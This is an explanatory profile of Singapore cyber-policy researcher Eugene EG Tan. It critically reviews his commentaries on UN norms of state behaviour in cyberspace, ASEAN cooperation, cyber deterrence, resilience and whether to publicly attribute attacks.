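# Eugene EG Tan: career and views on cyber norms, Singapore's cyber defence and AI

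## Who is Eugene EG Tan, and what has he worked on?

Eugene EG Tan (Tan E Guang Eugene) is a researcher in Singapore who writes about how states should behave in cyberspace, and how small states and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can influence that behaviour. He is an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University. Much of his work is short policy commentary, but he has also written a longer working paper on deterring cyberattacks and co-edited a book. He is not the law professor Eugene Tan Kheng Boon of Singapore Management University, or Eugene R.L. Tan of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, who writes on regional defence.

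Tan's training is in politics. According to his RSIS profile, he took a Bachelor of Arts at the National University of Singapore (NUS), then a Postgraduate Diploma in Arts (Politics) and a Master of International Studies at the University of Otago in New Zealand. His interest in aviation and state behaviour comes from the theses he wrote for the two Otago qualifications. He later taught in the political science department at NUS, on courses including the international politics of Southeast Asia, European politics, South Asian politics and Singapore's foreign policy. This background shows in his writing on cyberattacks, which is largely about what governments want from each other and says very little about malware.

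The RSIS *Centre Staff* page lists Tan's areas of expertise as state behaviour in international issues, cybersecurity, aviation, and Singapore's foreign policy. It does not list artificial intelligence for him, though it does for his CENS colleague Shantanu Sharma. The profile *Eugene EG Tan*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes his cyber expertise more specifically as cyber strategy, cyber diplomacy and cyber deterrence.

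### RSIS and CENS

RSIS is both a think tank and a graduate school. It counted 160 master's graduates and eight new doctorates for the academic year 2024-2025 (RSIS, 2026). It is also close to Singapore's defence establishment. The defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave its 30th anniversary lecture in September 2026, as CNA reported in *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026).

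CENS is one of its five research centres. The others work on defence and strategy, terrorism, multilateralism, and "non-traditional" security, meaning non-military threats. CENS says it was founded on 1 April 2006 and lists three programmes: cyber and homeland defence, social resilience, and radicalisation. Tan's subjects fall under the first. Benjamin Ang, who heads the centre, has been writing with him since at least 2017.

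Most of the pieces discussed below appeared as RSIS Commentaries, a series for quick responses to current events. Each carries a notice, as Tan's *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats* (2026) does, that the views are the author's own and not the official position of RSIS. His arguments are therefore not statements of Singapore's policy, but they do come from inside a fairly small policy community. CENS staff lecture at the staff colleges of Singapore's armed forces and of the Home Team, the country's police and other internal security agencies. Tan probably knows how officials think, and he seems to write mostly for them.

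### Early commentaries, 2015 to 2017

The earliest of these commentaries, Tan's *The Germanwings Tragedy* (2015), was published on 2 April. The previous month, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 4U9525 had locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground. After the September 11 attacks, many airlines had fitted cockpit doors that a pilot can keep locked for five to twenty minutes, even if the cabin crew enter the emergency code. Tan argued that this defence against hijackers had protected the co-pilot.

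He described the drawbacks of two remedies then under discussion. Requiring two people in the cockpit at all times would often put a cabin attendant beside the remaining pilot, and the attendant would usually lack the training to recognise or handle a crisis. Remote control from the ground would be expensive and would expose a closed system to cyberattack. He suggested instead placing an anonymous third person in the cabin, trained as a pilot and able to override the cockpit lock.

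That suggestion is not very convincing. An override in the cabin would offer a hijacker the access that the reinforced door is meant to deny, so the scheme depends on the third person staying anonymous. Tan also gave no estimate of what a spare pilot on every flight would cost. His objection to remote control is more interesting, given what he did next, because he was already treating a new network connection as a new way in for an attacker.

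He developed this in *Cybersecurity in Civil Aviation*, which RSIS published that September. Hackers had just broken into the databases of American Airlines and of Sabre, a large clearing house for travel reservations, and United Airlines had been breached in July. Tan argued that stolen passenger data was a lesser worry than the way airlines, airports, manufacturers and regulators all depend on information from one another, which lets an attacker pick whichever of them is least protected. He compared this to the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, where hackers used an air-conditioning supplier's credentials to get into the network and eventually collected card details from the tills.

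Aircraft and air traffic control were following the same trend. US government auditors had warned in April 2015 that someone might reach an aircraft's flight systems through the passengers' Wi-Fi. Newer traffic control systems share more data between ground and air, which makes routing more efficient but breakdowns more disruptive. A computer fault at one centre in Virginia led to more than 440 cancelled flights that August. Singapore could afford good systems but some of its neighbours could not, and ASEAN was about to open a single aviation market.

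Tan had a good case that the industry was exposed, but a weaker one that anybody was about to bring down an air traffic system. The airline breaches were real attacks, but on databases. The Virginia failure was not an attack, as Tan said, and the Wi-Fi route was a possibility that auditors had raised. He also said little about who should do what, beyond asking the industry to accept that responsibility for security is "indivisible". One idea in this piece recurs throughout his later work on states: a well-defended member of a connected system remains exposed through a badly defended one, and so has a selfish reason to help it.

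Tan wrote *China's New Cyber Security Policy* (2015) between those two pieces. In May 2015 China had announced a five-year plan to protect state secrets and data. Tan thought the plan had two motives, ordinary national security and the Communist Party's control of information. Beijing suspected that American software gave the United States access to Chinese users' data, and it had already made American firms that sold software to state-run financial companies hand over their source code. Chinese officials answered criticism by pointing out that the US government kept out Chinese hardware on similar suspicions. As evidence that the Party also wanted to control information, Tan cited a draft security law that mentioned "harmful moral standards", the arrest of the activist blogger Wu Gan, and the timing of these events.

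Timing is weak evidence of motive, so Tan hedged. He also noted a remark by the Chinese official Lu Wei, who wanted governments to manage cyberspace without companies and civic groups. The dispute over who should take part has continued in the UN talks ever since, and Tan and Ang were still writing about it in March 2026. In this early period, 2015 and 2016, Tan also wrote about the Iran nuclear deal, which fits the general interest in state behaviour that he brought from Otago.

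By January 2017 his subject was state power online. *Fight in Cyberspace* (2017) picked out four things that governments had done, or tried to do, during 2016:

- They used hacking to influence other countries' politics. US agencies accused Russia of breaking into Democratic Party computers and leaking the emails. Tan concluded that states should count the media and the electoral system as critical infrastructure, next to transport and finance.
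- They passed broad surveillance laws, in China and in the United Kingdom.
- They sought ways around encryption, most famously when the FBI took Apple to court over a dead terrorist's phone.
- They offered to protect private companies. The cyber head of the British agency GCHQ, Ciaran Martin, had proposed a government-run firewall that might one day cover businesses.

His most practical objection was to the last item. He conceded that small firms that cannot pay for good security might well benefit from a government shield, but argued that putting them all behind one would create a prime target, and that the state would take the political damage when it failed. The South China Morning Post ran a version under the headline *Why state-run cures against hackers may be worse than the disease*, which is rather stronger than what he argued. Singapore was planning to collect a great deal of data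 about its citizens as a "Smart Nation", and he was asking it to decide who would oversee the state while it did so.

A month later he and Ang wrote about fake news in *Clickbait: Fake News and Role of the State*, also for RSIS. The commentary considers several remedies and finds each inadequate. Technology companies cannot solve the problem alone, since they rely on outside fact-checkers whom critics accuse of bias, and even AI had trouble with stories that mix truth and falsehood. A government that declares itself the only source of truth may lose the trust it needs for people to believe its corrections. Citizens are poor at telling false reports from real ones, whatever their education. China's rule that people use their real names on social media makes lying riskier, but it works only behind a national firewall, and Singapore has an open internet. Laws have little effect on websites based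 abroad, such as in Macedonia.

The remaining option was shared responsibility, perhaps through a public-private partnership with "innovative tactics and technology", but this proposal is vague because the authors do not say what the partners would do. They are firmer in advising governments to be open, provide information quickly, and maintain public trust before a crisis.

From 2018 he wrote mostly about cyberattacks between states and the rules that might restrain them. The CENS publication list *Cyber and Digital* includes his April 2018 working paper on deterrence, a November 2018 commentary on ASEAN cyber cooperation, and two 2020 commentaries, one on attacks against healthcare systems during the pandemic and the other on Australia's response to a cyberattack.

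### The UN framework

Nearly all of this later work assumes some knowledge of a long United Nations negotiation on what the UN calls the security of information and communication technologies (ICTs). The subject has been on the UN agenda since 1998, when Russia introduced a resolution on it. Two kinds of body have done the work since then. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small set of states that negotiates a report by consensus, while an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. Tan counts six GGEs and two OEWGs.

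The 2015 GGE report matters most for Tan's purposes because it recommended eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, which are voluntary and carry no penalty. Among other things, states should not attack another country's emergency teams for cyber incidents or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also respond when another country appeals for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, hospitals and telecommunications on which essential services depend. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report. Tan (2025), in *Strengthening Multilateralism in Cyber and Information Domains*, recounts that ASEAN's members pledged in 2018 to follow the norms and published a checklist in February 2025 for putting them into practice.

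The norms are one of four parts of what diplomats call the framework of responsible state behaviour. Another is international law, which the expert groups agreed applies in cyberspace, though states still argue about how. The third part is confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely. The working group's 2024 progress report listed eight, including exchanging national strategies and sharing good practice on protecting critical infrastructure. The fourth is capacity building, which means helping states acquire the people, skills and laws they need to carry out the other three. In much of Southeast Asia, this help determines whether the rest of the framework is put into practice.

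The second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025. Its successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security. In March 2026, RSIS published Tan and Ang's commentary on the new body and the role non-state groups should have in it.

### The centre's UN work, and gaps in the record

Tan's centre, CENS, has played a small part in this process. It reports that the UN-Singapore Cyber Programme chose the centre's cyber team to lead a workshop on a norms checklist on the sidelines of the second OEWG, and that the team made oral and written submissions to the group in New York. States negotiate the texts at these meetings, and researchers only comment on them. CENS does not name the staff involved, so it is unclear how much of this work Tan did himself.

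Some basic facts about his career are missing from the public record. RSIS does not say when he joined, when he taught at NUS or what position he held there. Bylines from April 2015 and July 2026 both list him as an Associate Research Fellow at CENS, so he has held that post for at least eleven years. *Speaker*, his biography from Singapore International Cyber Week, a government-run conference, repeats the RSIS text almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm it.

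Besides his commentaries, RSIS lists three external publications by him since mid-2025: *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (August 2025), written with five co-authors; *Singapore* (October 2025); and *Wiring the Domains* (2026), a volume on cyber policy and emerging technologies that he edited with Ang, Helena Yixin Huang and Tan E-Reng. Most of his writing about AI is in his commentaries of July 2025 and July 2026, on militaries and digital threats.

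## What rules does he want for states in cyberspace, and how would they work?

Tan thinks the UN framework, with its eleven voluntary norms, is sound in principle. He is not asking for new rules, and thinks the priority now is how closely states follow the framework. His most direct account of what that would involve is *The UN Framework of Responsible State Behaviour for a Secure Cyber Environment* (Tan, 2024). He wrote it in March 2024, when ransomware was hitting hospitals, ports and government offices, and some states had reported malware planted in their systems for use in a later conflict.

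He compares the framework to rules of the road. If governments, businesses and universities know how a state is supposed to behave, they can judge how risky it is to deal with that state and adjust their relations with it. Businesses matter a good deal because his one example of the consequences a state might face for bad behaviour depends on them.

### The 3Cs

Tan's formula for making the framework effective is "compliance, cooperation, and consequences", or the 3Cs.

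A government complies when it brings its policies and decisions into line with the norms it has accepted. Tan claims that each breach makes states more likely to go back on the framework, which makes it less useful against the next attack. He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a government that follows the norms while its rivals break them will start to question what it gets in return.

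He uses "cooperation" to mean that states should not act unilaterally. They can publish joint warnings about a threat or run joint operations to disable the attackers. He also hopes that practical cooperation will help the UN talks progress.

Tan says that irresponsible behaviour should have consequences, but that these "should not be framed as penalties". In his example, a company decides not to operate in a country that ignores the norms. He calls this a business decision and "not a political tool" for denying a country its digital development. By the same reasoning, a responsible state is a less risky place to do business and should attract more investment.

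He does not really explain why penalties are the wrong way to think about norms. Judging by his remark about development, the reason may be that many of the governments he wants to win over are still building their digital economies and would distrust norms that gave richer states grounds to cut them off. It is also unclear who would impose the penalties. *The Potential and Way Forward for Greater Regional Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2021), an RSIS paper he wrote with his colleague Shawn Ho, notes that no state can enforce norms and international law on its own.

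The investment mechanism is weaker than Tan suggests. It makes most sense for a state that lets criminals run attacks from its territory or neglects its own defences, because a company there might well become a victim. But a state that hacks other countries can be a safe place to do business. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to close a factory because the host's intelligence service broke into another country's power grid, and even less if the host is a huge market. Tan cites no company that has left a country because of that country's conduct in cyberspace.

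It could also punish states that lack the means to stop attacks. If a poor country fails to stop an attack because it has no trained staff, and investors then stay away, it has less money to train people.

Tan (2020) had given a broader answer four years earlier in *Cyber Norms and International Law in ASEAN*, a chapter for a Konrad Adenauer Foundation volume. He described cyberspace as a world where attacks are low in risk and high in reward, and where the strong do what they want and the weak suffer. He argued that an agreed set of norms would affect even the states that refused to follow them, because flagrantly ignoring norms that the world had recommended carries a "great reputational risk". That risk at least applies to the factory case, since other governments may care about the power grid even if investors do not. It is unclear how much a powerful state would care about its reputation.

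### Three weaknesses

Tan acknowledges three problems with the framework. One is a lack of capacity and confidence. Some states cannot respond to an incident in time, and some have no working relationship with the state that needs their help.

The next is that governments share too little information and keep quiet about the vulnerabilities they find. Tan writes that the norms "commit" states to report these flaws, which is too strong. The norm, as ASEAN (2025) reproduces it in its checklist, is only that states should *encourage* responsible reporting. The difference matters because a government that wants to break into other people's systems can use a flaw nobody else knows about. Tan says that sharing needs "buy-in" from different parties, but he does not discuss this motive for withholding information.

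The last weakness he identifies is the supply chain. Attackers increasingly target the vendors that supply critical infrastructure, as in the Target breach he had cited in 2015. This reflects a change in attackers' targets more than a flaw in the framework. A norm on supply chains already exists, and the ASEAN checklist has several pages on it, with suggestions such as certifying products and making infrastructure owners accountable for their suppliers.

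### One request for help

To illustrate the capacity problem, suppose ransomware is spreading through one country's hospitals, and that country's investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in a neighbouring state. They want those servers taken offline that night.

Under the relevant norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for *assistance* from any country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also respond to appropriate requests to *mitigate* an attack coming from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty. Tan's summary combines these duties, but Kastelic (2021) separates them in *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute that Tan's commentary links to. Assistance can be almost anything that reduces the harm, including extra electricity for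 a country whose power stations are down. Mitigation is narrower and mostly technical. The state where the attack starts should take reasonable measures to stop it or limit its spread. The hospitals need the neighbour to mitigate the attack, though they may also want assistance from other countries.

The victim therefore sends a request, but when Tan was writing, it might not have known whom to send it to. IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* records that the UN launched a global directory of contact points two months later, in May 2024. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* (2025) mentions a template for communication to go with the directory, so requests are now easier to deliver.

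It is still unclear what the request must contain to count as "appropriate". Tan complained of this in 2024, and Kastelic had said in 2021 that somebody needed to establish it. Kastelic suggested that a request should describe the incident and specify the action wanted. That would help with the form of a request, but it would not settle harder cases, such as when the victim asks its neighbour to seize the servers without a court order or hand over a customer's records, or has weak evidence about where the attack began.

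The ASEAN checklist sets out some of the procedure. The neighbour should acknowledge the request and, if it can help, indicate when, how and on what terms. Under a related passage on the misuse of a state's territory, acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, which makes it easier for a government to reply. ASEAN also suggests that each state set out its position on requests for help in advance. But the checklist does not define "appropriate" either.

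Now suppose the neighbour does nothing. It may lack the people to act, it may be protecting the attackers, or it may sincerely think the request improper. The victim cannot easily tell which, and nor can a company deciding where to invest. An undefined term gives an unwilling state a respectable excuse and leaves an incapable one open to suspicion. A formal system of penalties would run into the same trouble, so in this case a definition would probably do more good than a threat. (Even a good definition would leave gaps. If the attack passes through a third country on its way, Kastelic points out, the norm gives that country no role.)

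Tan offers two remedies, both meant to avoid the slow UN process. Like-minded states can deal with particular threats among themselves, as Singapore and other members of an international group on ransomware already do. He suggests they could do the same for supply chains and for the technology that runs industrial equipment. Such a group could agree on what a proper request looks like and start using it. But the neighbour in the example may not be like-minded, and the group would then have no influence over it.

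Tan's other remedy is regional organisations. States cannot choose their neighbours, so a regional body may include the states that a voluntary club would leave out. Tan thinks progress may be faster there than at the UN, "especially if there is political will", though his own writing on ASEAN shows how hard that is to secure.

### ASEAN's part

Tan first made the case for ASEAN in October 2017, in an RSIS commentary called *The Challenge of Getting Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace*. A UN expert group had just failed to agree on a report, and some observers blamed Russia and China. Tan thought this view might be biased, because both countries had sat on all the earlier groups, including the one that produced the eleven norms.

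He pointed instead to a legal dispute. The American expert, Michele Markoff, would not support a draft that fell short of the group's task of exploring how international law applies. Cuba objected to treating a cyberattack as equivalent to an armed attack, because that would trigger a right of self-defence that small states lack the means to use.

Tan concluded that common ground might be exhausted for now, and that ASEAN should not wait for others. The European Union had pledged that September to uphold the norms, and some within it wanted a larger role in writing new ones. He warned that ASEAN would face a "fait accompli" if it kept silent. In his view, small states had the most to gain because norms set out their rights. He listed protection of critical infrastructure, freedom from political interference and the illegality of economic espionage among these rights, though only the first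 is among the eleven norms. He also recognised that China's position was ambiguous and that some ASEAN members leaned towards China, so Singapore might antagonise them if it used its turn as ASEAN chair in 2018 to promote the norms.

Singapore went ahead, and it worked better than Tan had feared. In September 2018 the ASEAN ministers responsible for cybersecurity agreed to "subscribe in-principle" to all eleven norms and to focus on helping each other carry them out. In January 2019 Tan spoke in Jakarta about what should come next, and that year he published a chapter there on the same subject, *Next Steps for ASEAN Cyber Norms*.

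Ang and Tan (2025) describe how this came about in *Cyber Diplomacy in Singapore and ASEAN*, a chapter for an EU handbook of cyber diplomacy. When the ministers' conference began in 2016, most ASEAN states had no minister or agency in charge of cybersecurity, so Singapore let each of them send more than one minister until they had settled who was responsible. Ang and Tan call ASEAN the first regional group to subscribe to the norms. This seems to conflict with Tan's own 2017 report of the EU's pledge, unless an EU policy paper counts for less than a joint decision by ministers.

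The checklist came out of the same effort. Singapore and the UN agreed in 2020 to develop one for countries in general, and Singapore and Malaysia finalised ASEAN's version in 2024. For each norm, it lists steps in policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy. States need not take all of them. Tan was involved in this work, so he is not an outside judge of it. He was a trainer at two workshops on the checklist in 2022, one of them in New York, according to RSIS's *Mr Tan E Guang Eugene*.

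Most of the obstacles described in the handbook chapter are political. During the second UN working group, its Singaporean chair, Burhan Gafoor, had to intervene several times to stop delegates from trading condemnations over Ukraine. ASEAN members have ties to both the United States and China and do not want to choose between them. They also differ greatly in capacity. Singapore and Malaysia have national strategies and agencies, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar lack money, infrastructure and skilled staff. Singapore has committed S$30 million to training and similar help and extended the funding to 2026.

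The chapter now seems too gloomy, at least about the UN. Ang and Tan thought the future of the talks was "still up in the air", but the working group ended with consensus on a final report and on the details of its permanent successor (UNIDIR, 2026).

### Useful ambiguity

In *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace*, Tan and Ang (2022) argue that ASEAN accepts that international law applies in cyberspace but has chosen not to say how. They say ASEAN governments treat sovereignty as sacrosanct but decline to define it because a vague position gives them more freedom in foreign and domestic policy.

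For the same reason, they object to measuring ASEAN against the EU. The EU has advanced legal integration, whereas ASEAN rests largely on geography and mutual benefit, and its members have a strong rule against interfering in one another's affairs. This contrast is convincing, but they overstate it when they add that EU states share a common language, since the EU has 24 official languages.

Comparing the EU and ASEAN is still useful even though they differ in kind. Chen and Yang compare them in *Different Shades of Norms*, a journal article of the same year, without treating ASEAN as an incomplete version of the EU. They argue that the EU tries to spread its own principles, while ASEAN's members either restate international norms in local terms or stress regional ones that protect their autonomy. The comparison led them to a conclusion close to what Tan and Ang describe.

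The 2022 article creates a difficulty for Tan's other work, because governments that value ambiguity for its flexibility will not hurry to provide the clarity he wants. In 2017 he wanted ASEAN to articulate its views, and in 2024 he wanted the 3Cs to give "clarity on what could happen" after a malicious operation. In November 2025, the RSIS commentary *Southeast Asia’s Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* still listed clearer positions on international law among the priorities. Tan's proposal to rely on regional organisations may be good for training and contact lists, but it is much less promising for deciding that a member, or a powerful neighbour, has broken a norm.

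### Can norms work without penalties?

Gatra Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, takes up that last problem in *After the Checklist* (2026), though he does not mention Tan. He praises ASEAN's groundwork but argues that "norms without a credible prospect of accountability are cheap". He worries that the region has agreed on a standard of conduct but has no shared way to determine when someone has breached it, so the checklist could become a yearly box-ticking exercise.

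He proposes that Southeast Asian states build a collective capacity for attribution, the ability to establish credibly who was behind an attack. They would start with the technical work, pooling intelligence and forensic skills and agreeing on a standard of evidence. They would then test the process privately on criminals and proxies, which is politically easier, before attributing attacks to states. Willing members could start without the rest. Attribution only identifies the culprit, so Priyandita also wants states to agree on a graduated set of responses, such as diplomatic protests, joint statements and coordinated indictments.

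Much of this fits Tan's views. Pooled forensics is a form of the cooperation and capacity building he asks for, and a coalition of willing members matches his idea of like-minded groups. ASEAN's checklist also suggests that each government adopt a framework for deciding whether to attribute an incident, including whether doing so is in its interest. Tan and Priyandita disagree mainly about what should happen after attribution. Priyandita wants the capacity to impose "reputational and material costs", which the targeted government would surely call a penalty.

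Louise Marie Hurel's 2025 paper for RUSI, *New Ways to Frame Responsible Cyber Behaviour Beyond the UN*, gives some support to Tan's side, though its published summary does not discuss his argument. Hurel found through interviews and workshops that most states link responsible behaviour to economic development and most consistently associate it with capacity building. Most also avoid publicly naming offenders, and instead condemn bad behaviour in general terms and respond with discreet diplomatic and technical measures.

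So Tan has judged his audience well. Many governments could accept a scheme that promises investment and training, while one that led with punishment would probably never get started in ASEAN. But Hurel's evidence is about how states think about responsibility, so it cannot show that their approach restrains anyone who wants to attack.

The evidence that penalties work is not clearly stronger. The Stimson Center (2026), an American think tank, judges that malicious cyber activity has been hard to manage through deterrence, governance or law enforcement. Priyandita gives no example of a state that changed its conduct after others named it as responsible for such activity.

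Attackers who are not states pose a further problem. Sriyai (2025), in *The Thai-Cambodian War of Cyber Attrition*, warns that such groups can keep doing social and economic damage long after the shooting between two ASEAN members has stopped. Sriyai thinks that non-binding measures can still gradually build a culture of accountability, and can prepare governments to respond together even where they cannot prove that a state was responsible. Tan hopes for roughly the same.

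Tan's own texts contain an answer to part of Priyandita's complaint. If a state breaks a norm because it lacks the ability to comply, as the neighbour in the hospital case might, training will help and punishment will not. A state that cares about investors or its reputation has something to lose by misbehaving, even without a formal penalty. But it will lose either one only if people know who was responsible, and the 2024 commentary does not explain how to establish that. Tan needs at least the technical half of Priyandita's proposal for his own "consequences" to work. Neither of them has much to offer against a large state that does not care about being publicly blamed and whose market is too big for investors to leave.

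## How does he think a small state can defend itself against cyberattacks?

Norms do little to stop attackers who ignore them, so a small state also needs other defences. In *Cyber Deterrence in Singapore*, Tan (2018) concluded that Singapore's ability to deter cyberattacks is "very limited" and that the country should concentrate on making attacks less rewarding.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack because it would probably lose more than it gained. Strategists usually distinguish two ways of doing this. A state can threaten to punish the attacker afterwards, or it can make the attack likely to fail, which they call denial. Tan instead uses "denial" to mean physically keeping dangerous technology out of an enemy's hands, as Israel tried to do when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. He discusses making attacks fail under the heading "mitigation". Measures of this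 kind, such as firewalls and backups, are most of what he recommends, and he does not mean them when he says that denial has limited value.

Denial, as Tan uses the term, is hopeless in cyberspace, though hardly anyone proposes it as a policy. Anyone with a laptop can attack, and destroying another country's computers would also destroy its health records. Inspectors could not check for cyber weapons as they do for nuclear ones, because an attacker who revealed its tools would show the defender which flaws to fix.

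### Why punishment is difficult

Tan takes punishment more seriously. Before retaliating, he says, a government should ask how sure it is who carried out the attack, how much damage the attack did, and what responses it has, from a diplomatic rebuke to sanctions or military force. Singapore has few good responses to a large state. "At best," he writes, it "could raise diplomatic protests". It is also so small, and its economy and infrastructure so exposed, that escalation could be catastrophic.

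Tan also cites a dilemma described by the writers P.W. Singer and Allan Friedman. If a government announces a red line and does nothing when an attacker crosses it, its next threat will be less credible. If it retaliates, it may cause more damage than it intended, start a wider conflict or punish the wrong country. Tan does not object to states having offensive cyber capabilities, but he thinks they should not use them as a threat.

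The paper is not consistent on this point. Its closing table of deterrents includes the threat of retaliation against states that destroy or disrupt systems, although Tan has just explained why such a threat from Singapore would not be very convincing.

Criminals are easier to punish. James Raj Arokiasamy, a hacker known as "the Messiah", attacked Singapore's servers from a flat in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian police arrested him using information from Singapore's police, and a Singapore court jailed him for almost five years. Tan also cites a study by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, which found that countries that had ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had fewer attacks that flood websites with traffic.

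### His framework

The paper makes six recommendations for Singapore:

- Develop a response mechanism, so that officials know their options before an incident.
- Build resilient systems.
- Share responsibility for security with companies and the public.
- Get better at detecting intruders.
- Create norms with some means of enforcement.
- Strengthen international law enforcement.

The fifth is surprising given his later work. In 2018 he wanted a "punishment mechanism" for states that damage another country's infrastructure, but by 2024 he was saying that consequences should not be framed as penalties.

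Most of Tan's practical advice is about robustness and resilience. A robust system keeps attackers out, and a resilient one keeps working after they get in. Tan quotes Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, who compared the usual state of cybersecurity to an M&M, hard on the outside and soft inside. Intruders were going unnoticed in networks for more than six months on average, so Tan wanted defenders to assume that someone was already inside and to invest in detection, backups and public drills. He also wanted legal protection for researchers who find and report flaws, because Singapore's computer misuse law exposed them to prosecution.

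His model is Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 that many blamed on Russia. It later planned "data embassies", copies of state data held abroad, so that the government could keep functioning even if it lost control of its territory.

Resilience deters by reducing what an attacker can expect to gain. A criminal who encrypts a company's files has little leverage if the company can restore them the same day. But resilience does not deter spies, because a backup doesn't help once someone has copied the data. Against espionage, Tan's table lists only criminal prosecution and international criticism, and a foreign intelligence service could probably tolerate both.

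It would also be hard to tell whether the framework was working. Tan defines success as fewer attacks, not zero attacks, and admits that would-be attackers who decided not to attack are hard to count.

*How Can Small States Deter Cyberattacks*, a comparison of Estonia and Singapore published on an Australian defence website, gives some support to Tan's emphasis on resilience. It also treats resilience as the foundation, though it classes it as denial. It leaves more room for punishment, provided that the response is proportionate and involves partners. This is a useful correction, since Tan argues mainly against a small state punishing a large one alone.

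### SingHealth and political pressure

A few months after the paper appeared, attackers stole data on about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest public healthcare provider. Tan briefly mentions the breach in *A Small State Perspective on the Evolving Nature of Cyber Conflict* (2020), an article for PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University.

After the breach, the chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency said that only a few countries had shown such sophistication, and that he could not reveal more for reasons of operational security. Tan called this "prudent". Identifying an attacker may depend on covert intelligence, and a government that publishes its evidence may expose its sources. He also concluded that a cyberattack can easily shake public confidence, so the country should practise for one as it does for fires.

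Most of the article is about why a state would attack Singapore. Tan uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, and compellence, which applies pressure until they do what you want. Cyberattacks suit compellence because the attacker can often reverse the effects once the victim gives in, and need not admit responsibility. His example is again Estonia in 2007, when Russian actors disrupted its networks over the removal of Soviet-era statues. Tan acknowledges that Estonia did not change its policy, so the example is better evidence that attackers attempt compellence than that it works.

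He points to late 2016, when Hong Kong impounded Singapore's armoured vehicles, apparently because Beijing disliked Singapore's position on the South China Sea. He argues that China could apply the same kind of pressure through cyberspace. That is a reasonable inference from China's capabilities, but he gives no example of China doing this to Singapore.

Tan thinks a small state can defend itself through diplomacy abroad, mainly through norms, and resilience at home. By 2020 his idea of resilience included resisting disinformation. This needs different defences because someone spreading false stories on social media is using the platform as its builders intended, so there is no flaw to patch. He recommends building trust in institutions, teaching media literacy and supporting independent fact-checkers.

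### Resilience and perfect security

In *Key Lessons on Cyber Resilience in Singapore*, a late 2023 article for the Tech for Good Institute, Tan distinguished resilience from "perfect cybersecurity". A resilient country still has serious incidents, but it recovers from them and adapts. Some of this resilience is as ordinary as using cash when the payment system fails on a weekend afternoon, or telephoning a hospital when its website is down.

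Tan drew three lessons from Singapore's experience. The first is that security should involve everyone who uses technology, not only the state. The second is that governments and companies have to maintain trust and recover it after a failure, and he interprets the public inquiry into SingHealth as an example of this. The third is that many of the best remedies have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

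His example was the bank DBS, whose digital services failed repeatedly in 2023. Singapore's financial regulator had already made DBS hold more capital. After another outage that October, the regulator told the bank to keep its branches and cash machines, concentrate on upgrading essential systems and stay out of new business ventures. The branches matter because they give customers somewhere to go when the app fails.

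He calls Singapore "a cyber-resilient nation" but also says that no incident has severely tested its collective resilience, which rather undermines the claim. A bank outage shows how the regulator responds to a disruption, but much less about how the country would cope with a week without power or telephones.

### Whether to name the attacker

In 2018 Tan thought governments should identify the states behind cyberattacks and, "if the situation calls for it", name them publicly. His later commentaries give a better idea of when he thinks public naming is called for.

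Tan's most detailed example is Australia. On 19 June 2020 its prime minister, Scott Morrison, announced that a state was behind attacks on government bodies, businesses and essential services, without naming it. Some Australian think tanks suspected China. In *Australia Under Cyber Attack* (2020), an RSIS commentary, Tan explained the advantages of leaving the name out. The attacker learns that the victim has found the operation and wants it to stop, and has a chance to back away. If it carries on, the victim can escalate by naming it. He thought Singapore had used the same approach after the SingHealth attack, when it blamed a state-sponsored actor without identifying it.

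But a threat to name an attacker works only if being named hurts, and Tan doubts that it does. He noted that Australia and the United Kingdom had accused Russia in 2018, with little effect except more hostility and mistrust. In PRISM he had cited the Australian analyst Fergus Hanson, who compared hackers to arsonists, some of whom enjoy the notoriety. If naming achieves so little, holding it in reserve cannot achieve much either. Tan is more persuasive when he argues from Singapore's interests that a small state that wants good relations with everyone has little to gain from accusing a large one.

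He took a much harder line on attacks against hospitals. In March 2020 a cyberattack forced Brno University Hospital, the second largest in the Czech Republic, to reschedule operations, move patients and delay some COVID-19 tests. Tan's *Cyber Attacks on Healthcare Systems* (2020), also for RSIS, urged governments to stop sheltering criminals who attack hospitals and to punish them harshly. He warned that a state operation against hospitals during the pandemic could kill so many people that it might amount to an act of war. He named no attacker himself, but he wanted states to speak out about other states' irresponsible behaviour. In 2018 he had said that small states should protest if Russia was found to have attacked Estonia. It is hard to make such a protest without naming the attacker, and he never quite reconciles this with his preference for discretion.

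Hackers compromised Orion, software made by the American company SolarWinds, and used it to spy on many US government agencies. Some observers called this an act of war. In *SolarWinds & Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), Tan replied that international law does not prohibit espionage, so retaliation might itself be unlawful, though states can prosecute spies under their own laws. Singapore found no sign of harm to its government systems, did not itself attribute the attack to anyone, and tightened its defences.

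Tan did not ask Singapore to name the attackers. He said that better defences alone would not change what attackers want, and that Singapore should do more to build confidence between states, for instance through a network for sharing information about threats. He counted the American disclosure of the breach as a confidence-building measure because it warned others how the attackers had got in. This suggests that a small state can publish the technical details that help other defenders without naming the culprit.

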